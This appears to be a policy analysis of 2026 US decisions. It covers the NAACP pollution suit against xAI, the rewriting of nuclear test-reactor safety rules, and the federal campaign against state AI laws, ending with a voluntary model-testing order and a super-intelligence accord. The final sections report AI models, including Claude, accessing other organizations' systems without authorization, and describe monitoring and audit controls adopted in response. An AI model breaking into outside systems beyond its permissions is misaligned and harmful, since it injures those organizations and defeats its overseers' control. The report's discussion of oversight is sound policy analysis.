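The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens sue polluters. It asked the judge to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting a full year would cost at most about $45 million, which is small compared with the price of a large AI data center. If the judge counted each of 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for the year would be about $1.2 billion.

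On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that cutting off the turbines' power would harm national security because it supplies Grok, the xAI model the Pentagon says it depends on, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. xAI later told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", in a brief quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

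If that is true, a sudden shutdown could be dangerous, and a judge would have good reason to avoid one. But the whole lawsuit would not necessarily have to end. A judge could order pollution controls, give the company time to install them, or let it keep enough turbines running for military work. The government would also need to show that the military's use of Grok depends on this particular plant and could not move to another data center.

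Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but could not end it alone, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it had that power.

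On 30 October Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, ruling that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted in its air pollution plan. xAI's best defense was that it had relied on the state's advice. Brown agreed that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its position, but held that this position did not bind the court (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law or what it would have to pay, but her ruling means that a state's assurance may not protect other companies that copy xAI's approach.

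### Who bears the health risk

According to Earthjustice, the nearest homes are half a mile from the Southaven plant and an elementary school is a mile away. Six schools are within two miles. The NAACP says in its complaint that Black residents make up a much larger share of the surrounding population than of the country as a whole. Fine particles and smog are most dangerous to people with asthma or heart disease, and smog can also spread from Southaven to the rest of the Memphis area, where hundreds of thousands of people live. Residents have filed a separate class action over the noise, which they say disrupts their sleep and lowers their home values.

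No one has yet shown how much illness the turbines have caused, and doing so will be difficult without monitoring. The permit process is meant to address the risk before anyone gets sick, by giving neighbors notice, a chance to comment, and limits they can enforce. Southaven's residents had none of these before the trailer-mounted turbines started running. Even if the NAACP wins, civil penalties under the Clean Air Act go to the federal Treasury, except for up to $100,000 that a judge can direct to projects that benefit public health or the environment.

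## Reactor safety rules rewritten to meet a deadline

On 23 May 2025 Trump set a goal of starting up three experimental nuclear reactors by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. He put the Energy Department in charge of approving them instead of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses commercial reactors. The department then rewrote its safety rules and shared them with the reactor companies before the public knew they existed. Four reactors met the deadline, but at least three of them ran at almost no power, and the department did not expect electricity from the new designs before 2027.

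### AI in the four nuclear orders

Trump signed four orders on nuclear power that day. AI matters much more in some than in others, and most in Order 14299, on reactors for national security. In it, he told the energy secretary to approve privately funded reactors on Energy Department land for "powering AI infrastructure" and other needs. He wanted the first one running within 30 months, or by late November 2027. He also told the secretary to release at least 20 metric tons of enriched uranium for private projects of this kind.

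Order 14302, the Trump administration's *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (2025), begins by citing "a global race to dominate in artificial intelligence". Order 14300, on the NRC, mentions AI once, alongside quantum computing, as an industry that needs a lot of energy. Order 14301, which set the July deadline, does not mention AI. It cites the national energy emergency and names data centers once, first in a list of possible users that also includes petrochemical plants and healthcare.

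The order behind the rewritten safety rules therefore has the weakest link to AI in its text. The link comes mostly from the financial backers of small reactors, including Amazon, Google and Meta, which hope such reactors will one day power AI. But no data center was waiting for a reactor on 4 July 2026. Even Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, which defends the program, concedes that officials chose the date "for effect" rather than to meet a specific need.

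### From the commission to the department

The NRC began work in 1975, after Congress decided to separate nuclear safety from nuclear promotion. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had been responsible for both. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Barack Obama, calls that dual role "a very strong conflict of interest" in NPR's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries*. The Energy Department kept authority over its own handful of reactors, which it used for research and weapons work on government land.

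Trump extended that authority to test reactors built by private companies, including some outside government sites. One obstacle was a federal law that gives the NRC authority over reactors meant to demonstrate "the suitability for commercial application" of a design. In Order 14301, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), he found that the new reactors were for research because they were meant to establish whether the technology works at all. On that reasoning, the department has authority over them as long as it sufficiently controls them and they don't produce commercial power.

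That finding is disputable because the developers are start-ups building prototypes of reactors they intend to sell. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the program "an attempt to subvert the laws and regulations" on commercial nuclear power. Developers respond that new designs need testing before anyone can sensibly license them for sale, and that the department's laboratories have tested reactors for decades. Isaiah Taylor, chief executive of the reactor company Valar Atomics, told NPR that the NRC "is not built for R&D".

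In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from the start-up Oklo to build and operate a small reactor called Aurora, citing "significant information gaps" about possible accidents and safety systems. Oklo could have applied again but never did. In August 2025 the Energy Department accepted three of Oklo's reactors into the new program, including a test version of Aurora. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had sat on Oklo's board until he took office that February.

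Oklo's spokesperson replied that the company had won its place in an open competition, had continued its safety analysis throughout, and would seek an NRC license for Aurora. The 2022 decision found only that Oklo had not supplied enough information to judge whether the design was safe. The department may have obtained that information since, but outsiders have more trouble checking because the department publishes less about its reviews than the NRC does.

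The reviewers were also short of time and people. About 30 department experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC had to assess 11 designs from 10 companies, and in November 2025 the department asked universities for volunteers to help. Seth Cohen, a department lawyer, had told company executives that his job was to ensure "the government is no longer a barrier". Under Order 14301, each company gets a team of officials who help move its application along and report directly to the secretary. The department says these teams have no authority over its safety reviewers, but a reviewer who wanted to delay a project would still know how closely the secretary was following it.

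### How the rules changed without public comment

The department sets rules for its reactors in federal regulations and internal orders. It must publish a proposal and take comments before it changes a regulation, but it can change the orders, which cover most aspects of how a reactor operates, without consulting anyone outside the department.

Officials used both procedures within a few months. Some worker safety standards, such as those on respirators and welding, were in regulations, so officials published their plan to drop them in January 2026. But they had already rewritten the internal orders over the fall and winter and given the new versions to the companies. The public learned of the rewritten orders from NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), which describes more than a dozen of them.

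By NPR's count, officials had cut over 750 pages and kept about a third of the original text. They replaced seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, with one 23-page order, so security accounts for well over half of the cuts. They removed detailed requirements for guards' firearms training, emergency drills and maximum working hours. They also reduced whole chapters on storing nuclear material and the barriers around it to bullet points.

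The changes in wording are better evidence than the page count, because cutting repetition can shorten a rule without weakening it. With a few exceptions, the old order prohibited discharging radioactive material into sewers the federal government doesn't own, while the new one states only that operators "should" avoid it. Officials also deleted a requirement to use the best available technology to protect water supplies from radioactive discharges. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told NPR that replacing "must" with "should be" is plainly a loosening.

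The department answered that it had removed only unnecessary and costly security requirements, and that cutting them would encourage innovation "without jeopardizing safety". This is plausible for some of the requirements, since the old directives applied to a department that also handles nuclear weapons, and a small test reactor may not need everything a weapons site needs. Lyman worries that the new text is so general that companies can "write their own ticket" on security. Several of the designs use uranium more highly enriched than ordinary reactor fuel, which he thinks could attract thieves.

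Shorter rules may not save much time. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC from 2021 until Trump fired him in 2025, said that detailed rules told contractors how to comply. Without them, a company has more freedom but also more to work out and defend. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, added that the old orders helped companies follow other laws that still apply. For example, a company that follows the softer wording on sewers could violate the Clean Water Act.

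### The radiation rule

For decades, reactor operators had to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when it was already below the legal limit. Suppose a job exposes a worker to half the permitted dose, and an inexpensive layer of concrete would reduce that to a tenth. ALARA requires the operator to add the concrete, which the legal limit alone would not.

The principle follows from a model in which any dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer, and the risk rises in proportion to the dose. In Order 14300, Trump criticized this model as lacking a sound scientific basis. Any extra cancers from very low doses would be too few to distinguish from the many that occur anyway, so it is hard to prove whether a safe threshold exists. Regulators have treated this uncertainty as a reason for caution, while Trump emphasized the drawbacks of that caution.

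Campbell expects dropping ALARA would let companies build with less shielding and have employees work longer shifts, which would lower costs but could raise workers' radiation doses. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, partly agrees with the change. She thinks the principle deserves reconsideration because regulators and companies have often applied it more strictly than the word "reasonably" suggests. Caffrey accepts that ALARA cost the industry money but doesn't think it caused serious problems.

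The department's account is hard to follow. Wright approved ending ALARA in a January 2026 memo, but officials had begun deleting it from the internal orders as early as August 2025. The department then told NPR that although ALARA was gone from the orders, "the ALARA standards have not changed".

### The engineer for each safety system

The old orders also required a company to name an engineer for each critical safety system, such as the equipment that shuts the reactor down. This person, the cognizant system engineer, had to understand everything about that system, including how it could fail. The department called the requirement an "unnecessary burden" and said other procedures would ensure safety.

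The rule made one person responsible for noticing when changes that are safe separately might be dangerous together, such as when one engineer changes a valve and another changes the software that controls it. A start-up with a few dozen engineers may already know who understands its shutdown system, and then the rule adds mainly paperwork. But these companies were building reactors within months, with new designs and changing parts.

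### Publication and the environmental exemption

In February 2026, in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, the department told NPR that the orders were on its Idaho office's website. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) quotes Lyman as calling their release "long overdue". By the time people living near the test sites could read the rules, it was too late to influence them, and two companies, Antares and Radiant, had already completed a preliminary safety analysis with the department.

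Huff criticized this secrecy most strongly. She thought some of the changes were "very clearly a loosening" and should have been open to public debate. The weaker environmental protections particularly disappointed her. She and Hanson both want nuclear power to expand, and they fear that secrecy will reduce public trust in it. Distrust has stopped nuclear projects before, so local opposition could later delay a company by years, far longer than the few months it saved in review.

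The categorical exclusion the department created for advanced reactors in early February also limits what the public can learn, because a NEPA review normally includes a public, written assessment of what a nuclear accident could do. Each company has to ask for the exclusion. According to NPR's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026), the department justified it by citing the reactors' built-in safety features, fuel type and limited amount of radioactive material.

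Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors nuclear power, thinks the exclusion is appropriate for some of the reactors because earlier department reactors had not caused significant environmental harm. He also doubts that written comments give the public much influence. Lyman objects that most of the new designs existed only on paper, so the department was relying on safety features that nobody had tested in a working reactor.

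A small reactor contains much less radioactive material than a large power plant, so its worst possible accident is smaller. But Lyman points out that the danger also depends on how close people live and whether anyone has planned for an evacuation. An exclusion based on design features does not settle either question. Both matter less in the Idaho desert than they would beside a data center in a suburb.

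### Five reactors start up

Engineers started up five reactors faster than many people thought possible. Research reactors usually take at least two years to build, according to Huff. Wright himself had predicted in November 2025 that only one or two would make the deadline (Exchange Monitor, 2026). The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026) gives the dates of the first four start-ups, and World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports the fifth.

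| Reactor | Company | Site | Reached criticality in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | 18 June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July |
| Groves | Oklo | Near Lockhart, Texas | By 6 August |

Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in eight months, its president said in a Department of Energy press release (2026). According to *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (Patel, 2026), Groves was the first of the five pilot reactors on private land. It is a test reactor for producing radioactive isotopes for hospitals and industry, not a prototype power plant.

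The department counted generously. Trump had asked for three reactors in a program "outside the National Laboratories". Of the four that met the deadline, only Ward 250 was outside a national laboratory, so a strict reading of the order would have put the total at one. Deployable Energy was also not among the ten companies originally selected, and came in through a related program that the department launched in March 2026. Neither point makes the construction less impressive.

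### What a zero-power test shows

When an atom of uranium splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. A reactor is critical when each split leads, on average, to exactly one more. If 1,000 splits lead to 990, the reaction dies out, and if they lead to 1,010, it grows. At criticality the reaction stays constant, which can happen at any power level. A critical reactor with a billion splits per second would produce only about 0.03 watts of heat.

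Idaho National Laboratory's *Reactor Criticality* describes how a reactor gets from criticality to useful power. In a zero-power test, operators pull back the control rods until the reaction sustains itself, with almost no heat and no need for coolant. They then start the cooling system and bring the reactor to its operating temperature at low power. Finally, they raise it to full power and check that it performs as designed.

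A zero-power test therefore provides information about safety, because it shows whether the engineers correctly predicted how the fuel would behave and whether they can start, hold and stop the reaction. An error in either could make a reactor dangerous at any power level, so it is much better to find it at this stage.

But many of the most serious accident risks come from heat. After a reactor has run at power, radioactive material inside it keeps giving off heat even when the chain reaction stops, and the fuel can melt if the cooling fails. Part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted this way in 1979. A zero-power test cannot show whether a reactor would survive a cooling failure. Mark-0 had no system for removing heat, according to Nuclear News' *Antares achieves zero-power criticality at INL* (2026).

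The Department of Energy (2026) announced that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". The test confirmed this only for operation at almost no power. John Wagner, the director of the Idaho laboratory, wrote that the reaction produced "essentially no measurable energy output" and was not full-power operation.

The tests are also weak evidence about the rewritten rules. A reactor running at such low power produces very little radiation or waste, so it barely tests the rules on shielding, discharges or disposal. It also poses little danger to the public, so Macfarlane's warning that the program was "how to have an accident" applies more to later stages. POWER reports that Antares plans to reuse Mark-0's fuel in its next reactor, Mark-1, which is meant to generate electricity. The rules on cooling, shielding and guarding will matter much more for that reactor.

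### How far the reactors are from a data center

Antares expects to produce electricity by 2027 and deliver commercial units in 2028. Its chief executive, Jordan Bramble, says the company is focused on defense and space, with the federal government as its first customer, so AI companies may have to wait longer. Valar rated Ward 250 at 100 kilowatts of heat for its first tests and says the design could grow to 5 megawatts of electricity. The smallest data center covered by Trump's permitting order would need twenty reactors of that larger size.

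Larger and older plants could supply power much sooner. The department is supporting the restart of two closed nuclear plants, Palisades in Michigan and Crane in Pennsylvania, with a combined capacity of 1,635 MW. It also hopes to add 2,500 MW of nuclear capacity by 2027 through a program for utilities. The NRC already regulates commercial plants of this kind. Even if the AI race requires more nuclear power before 2030, most of it will probably come from plants that don't benefit from the rewritten rules for test reactors.

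The Breakthrough Journal makes a better case for the program, arguing that test reactors let companies find mistakes while they are cheap to fix. The builders of the last big American nuclear project, at Vogtle in Georgia, repeatedly had to stop work to solve problems that a prototype might have revealed. This is a convincing reason to build test reactors, but it doesn't explain why companies had to build them by a particular holiday or why the public could not see the rules.

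### New rules at the commission

Trump also ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, which could affect far more reactors than the test program. In the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), he argued that the commission had spent decades protecting Americans from remote risks while ignoring the consequences of not building reactors. He noted that other power plants also harm people, such as through air pollution. The gas turbines in Southaven are one example, although a reactor could not have replaced them in time.

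Trump told the commission to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on extending an existing reactor's operation within a year. To enforce these deadlines, he called for caps on the hourly fees it charges applicants. The commission could still deny an application, or reject an incomplete one as it did Oklo's. But Trump also told it to cut staff overall, reduce its expert advisory committee on reactor safety to the legal minimum, streamline public hearings, and reconsider ALARA and the radiation model behind it.

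The commission had until 23 February 2026 to propose the new rules and until 23 November 2026 to finish them. It could not change its existing rules privately, as the Energy Department had, because its radiation limits and licensing requirements are federal regulations. An existing regulation stays in force until the commission has published a proposal, considered comments and issued a final replacement, regardless of the president's deadline.

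The two sets of changes combine to create a fast path for designs that the Energy Department or the Pentagon has already tested. Under Order 14300, the NRC should examine only the new risks of commercial use, not those the earlier review addressed. The commission and the Energy Department have agreed to set up such a path, and the commission told NPR that if the department's safety analysis is sound, the NRC "will build on that work, not repeat it". Macfarlane sees this as the greatest danger, because a hurried analysis of one test reactor could become the basis for licensing dozens or hundreds. The Breakthrough Journal calls for the NRC to use the department's test results "without surrendering independent review".

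The safety of the fast path depends largely on what the NRC counts as a tested design. Trump limited the path to reactors that "have demonstrated the ability to function safely", and the department has already described a reactor with no cooling system in nearly those words. If the NRC accepted a zero-power test, it could license a power reactor without independently checking how the design behaves when it gets hot. If it required results at full power, the fast path could save time without skipping that check, but the companies would first have to build reactors that none of them had finished by the July deadline.

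## The withdrawal of federal AI oversight and the campaign against state AI laws

The race with China also served as a reason to remove rules on AI itself. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In December 2025 he told officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold money from states that had them. That campaign has not stopped the main state safety laws. California's is in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. In June 2026 Trump set up federal security testing for the most advanced AI models, but participation is voluntary.

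### What the revocation removed

In October 2023, Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* describes Order 14110 as a broad set of safety, security and civil rights requirements, some of them mandatory. According to Counsel Stack, Trump cancelled it on 20 January 2025 as one of many revocations in Order 14148.

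Revoking Order 14110 immediately ended any duty that rested on the order alone, but guidance, contracts and regulations that agencies had already put in place under it remained in effect until the responsible agency changed them.

Trump dealt with these three days later in Order 14179. He told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that stood in the way of American AI dominance. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. Until they finished, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules permitted, so a rule could lose much of its effect well before its formal repeal.

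Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise, rather than repeal, two memos on how federal agencies use and buy AI. Fortune (2025) reported that under Biden, agencies had to stop using AI tools unless they could show the tools weren't harming the public.

Acts of Congress survived too, because a president cannot revoke them, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, whose definition of AI Trump used in Order 14179. General federal laws on fraud and discrimination still applied to companies that used AI. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told GovCIO Media & Research at the time that the best way to understand the repeal was to see what replaced it. Trump did not issue an order on testing advanced models before their release until more than sixteen months after the repeal.

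### The reasons Trump gave

In Order 14179, Trump wrote that AI systems had to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and that some existing policies were "barriers to American AI innovation". He wanted the country to "act decisively to retain global leadership". He did not mention China, a race or an emergency. Fortune pointed out that he did not name the policies he meant, which makes his claim hard to check.

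His two reasons support different changes. If a federal rule had pushed developers to slant their models' answers, he could have removed that rule and left safety testing alone. His complaint about barriers could apply to safety testing, but only if testing took enough time or money to matter, and he gave no figures. By December 2025 he was describing Biden's order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry", though American companies had stayed ahead the whole time it was in force.

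The AI Action Plan of July 2025 continued the policy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later summarized the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations that hinder America's ability to lead". But repealing rules does not supply the clear AI standards that officials said in the plan were missing. A hospital deciding whether to trust an AI system needs to know who tested it and how.

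Trump did support at least one rule about how AI models behave. The same month, he barred the federal government from using models with ideological biases or social agendas. A company that wants federal business has to take that into account when it trains a model.

### The attempts in Congress

Supporters of a national policy first tried to stop state AI laws through Congress, which can override them. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. ChatGPT was then only two and a half years old, so Congress would have been setting policy for a technology nobody could predict ten years ahead. The moratorium included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

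Supporters in the Senate made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, supporters could not win a majority for any version. Later in 2025, they tried and failed to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill.

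### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, after both attempts had failed. He wrote in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the country was "in a race with adversaries" and that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" to win it.

He complained that state laws create a patchwork of 50 different regimes, which is hardest on start-ups, that some of them require companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. His only example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning the use of AI in ways that disadvantage protected groups. He claimed that the law might force models to produce false results.

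An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so Trump gave officials several indirect ways to attack one:

| Method | Who acts, and by when | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by a new AI Litigation Task Force | The Attorney General, who had to create it by 10 January 2026 | A court ruling against the state |
| A public list of "onerous" state AI laws | The Commerce Department, by 11 March 2026 | Some further step, since the list has no legal effect of its own |
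| Loss of some remaining broadband money | The Commerce Department, by 11 March 2026 | Support in the broadband statute |
| Conditions on other federal grants | All agencies, with no deadline | Support in the statute behind each grant |
| A federal reporting standard for AI models | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), starting within 90 days of the list | Authority from Congress over AI models |
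| A policy statement on deceptive AI outputs | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by 11 March 2026 | Agreement from the courts |
| A national AI law | Two White House advisers, with no deadline | A vote in Congress |

The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy. Trump suggested it argue that such laws interfere with commerce between states, which the Constitution puts under the control of Congress. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in very small pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

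He also suggested arguing that existing federal regulations preempt the state laws. Trump had weakened this argument by removing federal requirements, because a state law is most clearly invalid when it conflicts with a federal rule, and there were few federal rules on AI.

The FTC's part of the plan depends on an unusual theory. Under this theory, a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers is forcing the developer to deceive consumers, so the federal ban on deceiving consumers overrides the state law. A judge might conceivably accept this for a discrimination law that changed what a model told people. The theory seems hard to apply to a law that makes a company publish its safety plan, because publishing a plan doesn't change the model's answers.

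Safety laws are more exposed to two other parts of the order. The Commerce Department had to identify laws that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects people from some kinds of compelled speech. The FCC had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state standards. Most state safety laws for advanced AI rely largely on disclosure requirements, so striking down or overriding those requirements would remove much of the laws' content.

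Federal grants can influence state AI policy without any court ruling. Trump told agencies to consider giving grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while they receive the money. A governor might sign because a grant is worth more to the state this year than a new AI law. The broadband condition closely resembles the one senators rejected in July, although Trump limited it to money left over after network construction and to what federal law allows.

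Trump said the proposed national law should leave some subjects to the states: child safety, the state's own use of AI, and data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A town would therefore keep much of its power to refuse a data center under that law. But the exceptions apply only to the proposed law, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a state's child safety law or an agency from attaching conditions to a grant.

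### The lawsuits and the House draft

The Justice Department's best-known cases against state AI laws began as lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI. The department intervened in xAI's challenge to Colorado's discrimination law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Intervening made the department a party to the case, so it can make its own arguments.

Colorado then repealed the law. That gave Trump the outcome he wanted in the one state he had named, though the repeal may have had other causes and set no precedent for use against other states. In July 2026, federal officials issued a proposal against state AI laws that still mentioned Colorado's, even though it had been repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

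In August the Justice Department supported xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. The department had already taken xAI's side in the Southaven turbine case in June. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the Minnesota filing as a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making the government a party. The ban is difficult to connect to a race with China, since nudification technology gives no country a strategic advantage.

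Neither case tests a law on the safety of advanced models. A ruling on discrimination or fake images might settle some general questions about state power over AI, but a court would still have to consider a disclosure law separately.

The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations in March 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

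The draft is much more balanced than the moratorium. It lasts three years instead of ten and gives the public some federal protection in exchange for the state laws it suspends. Its scope would depend heavily on the word "development", which probably covers state rules on how companies train and test their most powerful models but might not cover a ban on using AI to make fake nude images. It is still a draft, and any bill that Congress takes up after the new year will need support from Democrats, who won control in the November midterms.

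### The state laws that went ahead

While federal officials tried to stop them, three large states enacted safety laws for frontier models, the most advanced AI models of their time. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in the financial trade publication The Paypers, describes all three laws. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), gives more detail on the Illinois law.

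| Law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

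A safety framework is a company's written plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. Publishing one lets outsiders compare what the company promised with what it did. Officials learn from incident reports about failures that a company might prefer to keep private. Neither measure guarantees that a model is safe, because a company can publish a weak framework and follow it perfectly. Illinois went further by requiring someone outside the company to audit the company's work.

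The threat of lawsuits and lost grants did not deter Illinois, which enacted its law seven months after Trump's order. Colorado's repeal suggests that such threats can work. But the difference may have more to do with the laws than with the threats, because a law that covers a handful of very rich AI developers faces less opposition within a state than one that affects many ordinary businesses.

### The patchwork argument

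Trump's objection to 50 separate state regimes was reasonable. A developer normally offers the same model throughout the country, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. California legislators then set policy for people in Ohio, who cannot vote for them. Even similar laws can require separate forms, definitions and lawyers.

The burden on companies depends on whether state laws conflict or merely differ. Suppose a frontier model breaks into an outside computer system during a test, and both California and New York count this as a reportable incident. The company has 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York, so it can meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours. This adds some work, but not much for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. The burden would be much greater if one state required something that another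 prohibited.

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it largely excludes start-ups, the companies Trump was most concerned about. His concern applies more to laws like Colorado's, because rules on using AI to make decisions about people can reach many smaller employers and lenders.

Even if the race with China is close, the case against state AI laws needs evidence that they slow American companies down. Trump's order does not identify any model that a state law delayed. His supporters can fairly answer that most of the laws were too new to have delayed anything by December 2025, and that preventing a patchwork of state laws is easier than removing one. Those points support passing a national law promptly, but they do not explain why states should stop regulating AI before Congress has agreed on one.

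On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan coalition of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Trump had also asked for a single national policy, but he wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard, so the two sides disagree about how strictly it should regulate AI companies.

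### Federal testing of advanced models

Trump returned to federal oversight of advanced models on 2 June 2026 with Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He opened the order by crediting American leadership in AI partly to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

The order assigns work to agencies but places no duty on AI companies. According to the White House text, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model before releasing it to the public.

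The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Trump explicitly ruled out a mandatory licensing or preclearance system. A company can therefore decline the review, or release its model regardless of what the review finds. Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes. Ropes & Gray called the order "a voluntary framework with mandatory implications". A company that hopes for federal contracts may well find it hard to refuse an invitation from the NSA.

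The race argument shortened this review. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that it could make American companies less competitive. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump explained at the time that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as quoted in binarybreakaway's newsletter article *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

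The review delays only a model's release. Meanwhile, its developer can keep using the model internally, including for research, and can train the next one. Officials' hesitation over a 90-day review is understandable, since that is half of a six-month lead, but companies would have lost sales and let competitors catch up in the market, which is a smaller loss than three months of technical progress. The longer period would also have given testers three times as long to find a dangerous ability.

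Outsiders cannot tell how well the program works. The administration completed its framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September, amid growing concern about AI threats. The NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers, but that reason does not apply to the companies' names or the terms on which they participate.

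### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models got into outside computer systems. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

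The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended behavior during training and use. A separate internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess the monitoring independently. An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

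These are sensible measures, and the third resembles the audits Illinois will require from 2028. The companies' willingness to sign suggests they don't consider outside audits a serious obstacle to competing with China. But Illinois can enforce its law, while Trump called the accord only "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

A news report the same day gave reason to doubt that they would. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organizations' systems. An internal control team is of little use if executives can ignore it, so much depends on whether the outside auditors and board committees are truly independent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called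 the accord only "a start", and the signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

Trump signed Order 14434 the same day, telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official communications. The order does not change any company's duties. According to the law firm Wiley in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until formally amended.

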